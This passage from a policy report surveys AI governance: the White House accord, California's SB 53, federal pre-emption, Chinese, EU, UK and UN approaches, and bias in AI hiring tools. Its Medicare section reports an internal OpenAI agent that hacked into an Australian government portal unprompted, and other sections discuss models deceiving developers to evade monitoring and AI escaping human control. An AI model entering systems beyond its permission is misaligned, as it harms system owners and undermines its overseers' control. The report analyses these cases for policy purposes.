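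Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well California enforces its law. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies sent to legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary, but without company names.

### What six companies promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

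1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

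The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is softer, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by that same day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

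On paper, the accord is in some ways stronger than the state laws. It should put outside auditors into six companies, a year before Illinois requires any, and it directly addresses models that break into other people's computers. Supporters of executive control can say that Trump secured the accord in an afternoon, while state legislators spent years on laws that require less.

But a company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but doesn't commit anyone to support them. It also covers only companies that chose to sign, and Microsoft and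 Amazon did not.

Officials who used export controls against Anthropic in June could find a way to punish a company that embarrassed the president by ignoring the accord, although they could also overlook the same breach by a company they liked. Enforcement under state law is more predictable. If a company writes its accord promises into the framework it publishes in California, the state's attorney general can fine it for breaking them.

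### An agent in the Medicare portal

The run of incidents that preceded the accord included one in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released through the Australian parliament:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards of a public model, is researching medical spending. It tries and fails to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacks into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.
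- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. It says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.
- **11 September:** Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours later.
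- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials hear of the breach, nine days after the email.

The government then made the breach public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

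No state law required OpenAI to report any of this. SB 53 was the only one in force, and it recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and the result is death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The threshold is the same as in the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is hurt.
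- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The breach fits none of these. Nobody was hurt, and the agent attacked someone else's server but, as far as the published documents show, did not deceive OpenAI. New York's amended law follows California's approach, so it probably would not have covered the breach either. The 2025 version might have, because it covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm.

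OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so if it had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. New York's deadline would have been 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the longest delay, the eight weeks OpenAI took to discover the breach, because both periods start only once a company knows about a breach.

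The report would also have gone to the wrong place, California's emergency office, which may pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. SB 53 has no provision for telling a foreign government or the owner of a hacked system, so Australia would have had to rely on Washington to tell it.

Two other parts of SB 53 come closer. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. An agent's unprompted hack of a government website is relevant to that assessment, but the law doesn't require the company to list individual incidents. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars limits this protection too, and that it is unclear what the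 state will do with companies' incident reports.

Had the accord existed in June, it would have covered the behaviour, since one of its stated aims is to keep models out of other people's systems. The board's committee would have heard about it, but none of the four layers requires a company to tell a government or a victim.

The case therefore supports part of the critics' charge. California's law has force, but it focuses on disasters and did not cover this incident, which was a serious warning but not a disaster. The legislature could fix that with a short amendment requiring developers who discover that their model has entered a system without permission to notify the system's owner within days. It could also require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to discover such intrusions sooner.

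### The attempt to displace state law

Trump signed Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over AI laws that the task force considered unconstitutional or already pre-empted. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws, and states with such laws could lose some of their money from a $42 billion federal broadband programme. Trump's advisers were also to draft a bill for Congress that would pre-empt state AI laws.

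The order has exceptions for child safety, most data-centre rules and a state's own purchase and use of AI, but they apply only to the draft bill. The task force can still sue over a child-safety law if it finds a legal argument against it.

The federal government may have few good legal arguments against SB 53, because Congress has passed no general AI statute for it to conflict with. The government can argue instead that California is regulating commerce in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states produce nearly all of that pork. The funding threat is also open to challenge, because Congress set the terms of the broadband grants and presidents can't freely add their own conditions.

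In March 2026 the White House (2026) published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations to Congress. It asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that place undue burdens on AI and to keep states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep their zoning powers and their general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. The White House also advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. Congress has not enacted the plan.

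The pressure has had some effect. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, and in May the state replaced that law with a narrower one. Legislators had already delayed the original and were trying to rewrite it, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause. The frontier laws have fared better. SB 53 remains in force, and New York has opened registration for the developers it will regulate, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois passed the strictest of the three seven months after Trump's order.

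### What a single national rule would add

The main duties in the frontier laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to track two or three similar reporting rules. The usual argument for a single rule, that it would spare start-ups from complying with many, is therefore weak for these laws. It is stronger for laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which may apply to a small company in every state where it has customers.

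For frontier models, the Medicare case provides a better argument. A state emergency office has no embassy in Canberra and no intelligence service to judge whether one agent's behaviour is part of a pattern. A federal agency could receive a single report, warn the foreign government the same day and compare the incident with others. Another objection to relying on California is democratic, since its legislature in effect sets rules for models used across the country but voters in other states can't vote it out.

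California's SB 53 bars cities and counties in the state from making new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models. It also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer could then follow the federal reporting rules instead, but breaking them would also violate California law.

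This sequence is sensible because the state rule stays until something at least as strong replaces it. The accord wouldn't qualify, since it doesn't require incident reporting. Executive Order 14365 reverses the sequence by seeking to remove state rules while the federal replacement is still a proposal. Someone who sincerely wants one national rule has good reason to support a federal statute and oppose the lawsuits.

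### What ten thousand comments changed

Between 6 February and 15 March 2025, the White House invited public comments on its planned AI strategy, and it later published 10,068 of them. The Harvard working paper *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed all the published comments.

They read 45 submissions closely and used a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to sort all 10,068 by type of sender and outlook. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model assigned the same sender type about 99% of the time and the same outlook about 85% of the time. After discarding 485 submissions as off-topic, unserious or too vague, they were left with 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society".

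That last label is broad, covering individuals, universities and campaign groups, but also trade associations and non-technology companies such as JPMorgan Chase. The filter may also have affected the results. One discarded comment said that AI "has no place in the future of America", which is a view about policy, though not a detailed one.

Carvão and colleagues found that companies and campaign groups differed widely. Companies mostly wanted light regulation and federal pre-emption of state laws, and the investment firm True Ventures warned of a "50-state AI regulatory morass". The companies disagreed on other matters. Anthropic asked for mandatory security tests and tighter export controls, while Meta opposed controls on open models. Campaign groups and academics wanted audits for bias, legal remedies for people harmed by AI and a larger role for the states. Another 463 comments contained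 little detailed policy but strong opposition to the way AI was developing, often because companies had trained models on copyrighted work.

The study appeared in June 2025, a month before the Action Plan, so it shows only what each group asked for. Comparing those requests with the plan shows roughly which ones were met. The companies got a commitment to cut regulation, support for open models and pressure on states with restrictive laws. Anthropic got government testing, though not a requirement that companies submit to it, and stricter enforcement of export controls. Both sides got more training for workers. The plan didn't include the bias audits or legal remedies that campaign groups wanted, and it didn't address copyright.

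The comparison shows that thousands of comments from the public didn't move the plan far from "dominance," which Trump had made federal policy before the consultation opened. Because that policy came first, officials may already have agreed with the companies, so the comparison doesn't prove that the companies' comments persuaded anyone. Officials had no legal duty to answer the public's comments, because the plan was a strategy and not a regulation.

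California's consultation had a clearer effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, and SB 53, which cites the group's work, is largely a transparency law. The experts probably had more influence because legislators needed a bill the governor would sign and could tell from the report what he was likely to accept.

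### Enforcement by lawsuit

Attorneys general don't need an AI law to sue a company. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

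Suits like these could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53, since states can often seek a penalty for each violation and a court order to change the product. They would probably survive the pre-emption that the White House proposed in March, which would leave general consumer-protection laws in place. Their main drawback is timing, because a court can compensate a family years after a child is harmed but is poorly placed to decide in advance which safeguards a model needs.

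On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models before they cause harm. Claims Journal reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

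The suit is unlikely to succeed. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition law must show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm has not happened yet. A judge would also hesitate to halt a national industry under a statute that legislators wrote for dishonest businesses. But even a failed suit can be useful if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, which could show whether the companies thought the danger was greater than they told the public.

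## How China, the European Union and Britain combine control and safety

Other governments don't fit the American camps. China's government controls AI tightly and treats it as a field of rivalry, but also regularly issues safety rules. The European Union's parliament and member governments wrote a safety law that excludes military AI. Britain's prime minister personally leads AI policy and describes it mainly in terms of safety.

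### China: content rules and self-reliance

China has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes, and ministries regulate AI through narrower measures. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow interim rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies. A model's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to subvert the state. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the regulator.

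A 2024 technical document describes how companies test their models against these rules. The provider writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material, with a visible mark for people and hidden data in the file for online platforms.

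Some of these rules protect the public, such as labels that help people recognise faked videos. But the same system keeps chatbots from discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, and citizens who object have no independent court or opposition party to turn to. China imposes many of the testing and labelling duties that American safety advocates want, but without the accountability they expect to come with them.

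Chinese officials present safety and self-reliance as parts of one policy. In July 2026 a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced next steps that began with faster independent innovation and included quicker work on an AI law, according to TMTPost's *NDRC: Legislative Process for AI Law to Be Accelerated*. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, also calls promoting innovation the first priority.

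Caixin reports that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the planning agency, said the government would speed up a comprehensive AI law, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms, and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers will have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, but they will get transition periods and "sandboxes" in which to try products under looser supervision, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In the reported remarks, Wang did not say when the law will come.

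Until it does, regulators rely partly on documents that are voluntary in name. TC260 drafted its framework with research institutes and companies, under the internet regulator's guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026), says the framework isn't mandatory but regulators can measure companies against it. Similarly, American developers in 2026 could in theory decline a review but had good reason not to.

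### China's warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials worry about losing control of AI as well as about forbidden speech. The 2024 version of the framework already included the risk that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control, and the 2025 version added a possible sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under guidelines from May 2026, developers should improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by AI agents, and users should keep the final decision. TC260's newest framework warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement.

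The strongest statement is *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published that November under the name Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted on LessWrong, called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

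Two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The two positions are compatible if Beijing accepts the danger but rejects the American remedy of slowing down. The *Qiushi* essay supports that reading. It accuses unnamed countries of treating too much of AI as a security matter and of splitting the industry with export controls. It also proposes that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health, which would postpone cooperation on the problem it finds most alarming.

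An essay in a party journal is good evidence of what officials are now allowed to say, but weaker evidence of what they will do. The Straits Times notes that China's standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Even so, it is harder to argue that American safety rules would be unilateral, because China already requires its companies to test and register their models. Those companies have remained close behind the leading American developers.

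### The European Union: a law with many authors

The EU's AI Act came out of a long negotiation among several institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amended it heavily, and Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit decisions. It also covers general-purpose models, with stricter duties for those that could pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

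The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only broadly, so the Commission's AI Office organised a code of practice to fill in the details. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part, including developers, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the work and produced three drafts before the Commission published the final code in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

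Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the many participants did not have equal influence over the code. They reported that model developers got dedicated workshops with the experts drafting it, while most other participants had far less access. They argued that this weakened the code. For example, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess to a list of risks they could choose to consider.

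The complaint is fair, though the experts did need to learn from developers what a test can measure. They also kept strict rules on the dangers that worry security officials, requiring signatories to assess whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, enable serious cyberattacks, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control. The drafting seems to have served people worried about discrimination less well than those worried about catastrophe.

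The code also fits the kind of incident that Australia suffered better than California's law does. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model within five days of learning about it, even if no one has died. It is less clear whether this would apply to an internal research agent that the company never sold.

### Who enforces the AI Act, and from when

National authorities enforce most of the Act, but the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. The EU already has roughly what supporters of a limiting statute want in America.

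Other parts of the Act are behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the May 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
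| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Lobbying probably mattered too, since the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. The delay supports the criticism that wide negotiation produces slow rules. It also shows that the rules for the most capable models, which one central office enforces, were easier to start on time than rules that depend on standards bodies and 27 national governments.

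The Act does not apply to AI used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government agency or a private company operates it. If the same system also has civilian uses, the Act covers those. Member states insisted on the exclusion because the EU treaties leave national security to them. As a result, the Act gives people much less protection from their own security services than from employers and banks. It also would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had it arisen in Europe.

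### Britain: safety policy from the prime minister's office

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other committees question the prime minister, that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The institute wrote that nobody has a method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

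Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), its central principle is that humans always keep control of AI systems. Governments would also agree on risk and incident disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use. At home, Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, made up of ministers.

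This is executive-led governance justified as public safety. Outsiders have had some influence on it. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP who questioned Burnham at the hearing, writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that his committee's report on AI safety, published two weeks earlier, contained many of the principles the prime minister adopted. But Parliament has given the institute no power to demand a model or stop a release, so its tests depend on the companies' cooperation.

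A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter, but EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the government plans legislation alongside new cybersecurity reviews. A British prime minister with a majority in the Commons can usually pass a bill within a year, so the lack of an AI law is much more of a choice in Britain than in Washington. Waiting for the G20 is risky because its members act by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone, although Burnham could argue that Britain is a small market and that American companies might withhold their models from a country with stricter rules.

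### Whether the same words mean the same thing

Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", so China could probably sign Burnham's central principle. But the signatories might be making different promises if Guo and Zhang are right that American, European and Chinese officials mean different things by "safety".

The texts that Guo and Zhang analysed include the AI Act, Biden's Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, though they don't list the full collection. They scored how closely two terms are associated with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

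NPMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of fifteen-term windows of text that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 1 means the two terms always appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict. The researchers also linked associated terms into a network for each government and identified which terms had the most connections and which were connected to other well-connected terms.

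By the second measure, the leading European terms, such as "conformity assessment" and "notified body" (an organisation that checks products before sale), concern certification. The leading American terms are fields of use, including education, employment and finance. The leading Chinese terms concern generated content and its labelling, which fits the rules Chinese regulators issued. Guo and Zhang infer that technical adjustments alone cannot align the three governments' rules.

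The data are too thin for so strong a conclusion, especially on the American side. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American texts, against 154 in the European ones. The two words most closely associated with it in the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability", each appear in exactly 15 windows. A single mention would produce that count, because the fifteen-term window moves one term at a time. The finding that Americans treat safety as an engineering property therefore seems to rest on about one mention of each word. The European link between "safety" and "health" rests on far more data, but the AI Act repeats "health, safety and fundamental rights" as a stock phrase. Because the comparison is between a long product law and a presidential order, the results may also reflect differences between kinds of document as much as between governments.

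Policy texts are also a poor guide to enforcement, as Guo and Zhang acknowledge. Nobody could have predicted from counting words in American policy texts up to 2025 that the Commerce Department would force a model offline for 18 days, or from reading the AI Act that its high-risk rules would start late. Governments can also cooperate without a shared definition of safety. If China and the United States build the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September, each could warn the other about an escaped agent without agreeing on what *anquan* means.

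### What the United Nations can decide

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual summary of the evidence. Under the resolution, their reports should inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that ends with a summary from its co-chairs. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, which leaves the same gap as the EU's law.

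The United States opposed the panel from the start. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

In its first year the panel produced a report, and the Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in early July. *The World Urgently Needs to Improve AI Governance* (Zhang Xiaoru, 2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua, says the panel warned that rapid, uncontrolled deployment of AI carries great risks and called for good global governance. In Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global mechanism. Delegates agreed on the importance of adaptable rules, technical cooperation, human rights and narrowing the digital divide. Xinhua reports no specific commitment by any government or company.

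That result is modest, but the panel could still become useful as the UN's climate panel did, by giving governments a common account of the evidence before they negotiate. The Dialogue also allows countries that have no frontier developers and no seat in talks between the United States and China to present their views. China has backed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai in 2026. The *Qiushi* essay presents it as a response to demands from developing countries, but also criticizes global AI governance for having too many competing forums.

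## Bias, misinformation and job loss: the evidence and who acts on it

Most people are more likely to apply for a job through software that ranks them, ask a chatbot about an election, or find that companies have stopped hiring beginners than to encounter an AI agent that breaks into a government portal. Researchers have measured the harms in all three cases, but with very uneven success, and the federal government has given up some of the tools it had for dealing with them.

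### Two meanings of bias

Civil-rights groups use "bias" to mean unequal treatment of people. American law recognises two forms of it in hiring. Disparate treatment is deliberate discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral excludes one group much more often than another and the employer can't show a good business reason for it. Since 1978, federal regulators' rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact has been to check whether one group's success rate is below four-fifths of another's. If software passes 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold, and the employer would have to explain the difference.

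Trump used "bias" differently in Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which is mainly about political slant in a model's answers. Its best-known example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures users asked for. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as a dogma that models should not favour. It applies only to government purchases. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write the requirement into contracts.

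In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models leaned left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But fixing political slant doesn't fix racial bias, since a model that sounds left-wing about taxes may still mark down a Black applicant.

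The two meanings can also conflict. A developer who adjusts a hiring tool so that it rejects fewer women is removing bias in the civil-rights sense, but the administration may see the adjustment itself as bias. The Justice Department (2026) took that view when it intervened against Colorado's original AI law. It argued that a duty to prevent unintended disparate impact violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. An official called such laws an order to "infect" products with "woke DEI ideology".

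The constitutional argument has some force where a developer would have to treat people differently by race, since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. It is weaker where the developer could drop a criterion that excludes one group and doesn't predict who will do the job well.

### What audits of hiring models find

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, gave five widely used models about 361,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned names that suggested the applicant's race and sex, so any average difference in scores had to come from the names. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, and scored Black men lowest among similarly qualified applicants. At a plausible cut-off score for hiring, the gaps would change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage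 points.

That is close to what human recruiters do. When the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fake applications to large American companies, applicants with distinctively Black names were about two percentage points less likely to hear back. But unlike a biased recruiter, who affects one company, a biased model can affect every company that uses it, so the same person may be rejected by all of them.

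The direction of the bias is less certain. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added ordinary details to the test, such as the employer's name and how selective it was. Models that had seemed fair then favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%. In a 2024 study, an older kind of model favoured white-sounding names in 85% of comparisons. A model can pass a test for bias and then fail after a small change in the prompt, so an audit of a general model reveals little about the tool an employer has built on it.

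### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading American lawsuit over AI hiring tools, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). His lawyers argue that software trained on an employer's existing staff can reproduce old prejudices. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only qualifications.

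The judge is Rita Lin, who also heard Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. She threw out the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Her main rulings since then have mostly gone against the company:

- **May 2025:** Lin lets applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at this stage, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. More than 15,000 people have joined.
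- **June 2026:** She allows claims under California law, even from people who live and applied elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters. The lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress her finding that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination.
- **July 2026:** She refuses to let Workday appeal immediately against her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

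The age claim could still fail on the July issue. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that this part of the age law protects employees but not applicants, and the appeals court for California may eventually agree.

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's reply of 10 November. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", and says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Employers switch those features on and configure them. Only 112 of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had done so, while nearly 500 had not, and applicants described the same rejections and silence from both groups. The plaintiffs' expert had no data on age.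 Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday has a good point that silence from an employer is weak evidence of discrimination. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, so about twelve in thirteen applications led to no offer, regardless of what the software did. But applicants could hardly have better evidence, because nobody told them whether software had ranked them. Almost four years into the case, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate.

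### Who can act against biased software

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. Under Biden, it told employers that they could be liable for an AI tool's disparate impact, and it filed briefs supporting Mobley, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. It later deleted its guidance. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases as far as the law allows. The Associated Press reported that the EEOC planned to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September.

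Mobley's case survived because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment statute in 1991 and lets individuals sue. A president can tell an agency to stop enforcing a law but can't repeal it. Private suits are slow and expensive, though, whereas the EEOC could demand an employer's records before anyone went to court.

Some states have their own rules. Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Users also had to assess the likely impact of their systems and run a risk-management programme. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists all of these among the duties that legislators removed in May 2026, before the law ever took effect. The replacement, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, works roughly like this for a job applicant:

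1. The employer tells applicants that it uses software which materially influences its decisions. A prominent link is enough.
2. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played and how to find out what data went in.
3. The applicant can correct false data, though not the software's score, and can ask a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

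The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must not simply default to its output. The second requirement is hard to meet. In the University of Washington study *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with the help of AI recommendations, some of them deliberately biased. When the bias was severe, people followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

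The new law has other weaknesses. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. But the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year's work, enough for two-fifths of a full-time post. The attorney general has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that such a statement isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

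Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and if someone sues under them, the court divides liability between the employer and the developer. Contracts that shift either party's share to the other are void. These rules settle for Colorado much of what Workday is disputing in California.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may not begin then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that in April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred the attorney general from acting on violations until after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and that the order covers any replacement law. Mills reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) that enforcement was still suspended in October.

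Colorado's law no longer requires anyone to test hiring tools for bias, but New York City's has required it since 2023. Employers there must commission a yearly independent audit and publish a summary, with fines of up to $1,500 a day per violation. The city's experience suggests that such a rule achieves little unless someone checks compliance. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and when researchers checked 391 employers in 2024, only 18 had posted an audit. In December 2025, the state comptroller found that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one likely violation, while state auditors who looked at the same companies found at least 17.

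### How well chatbots persuade

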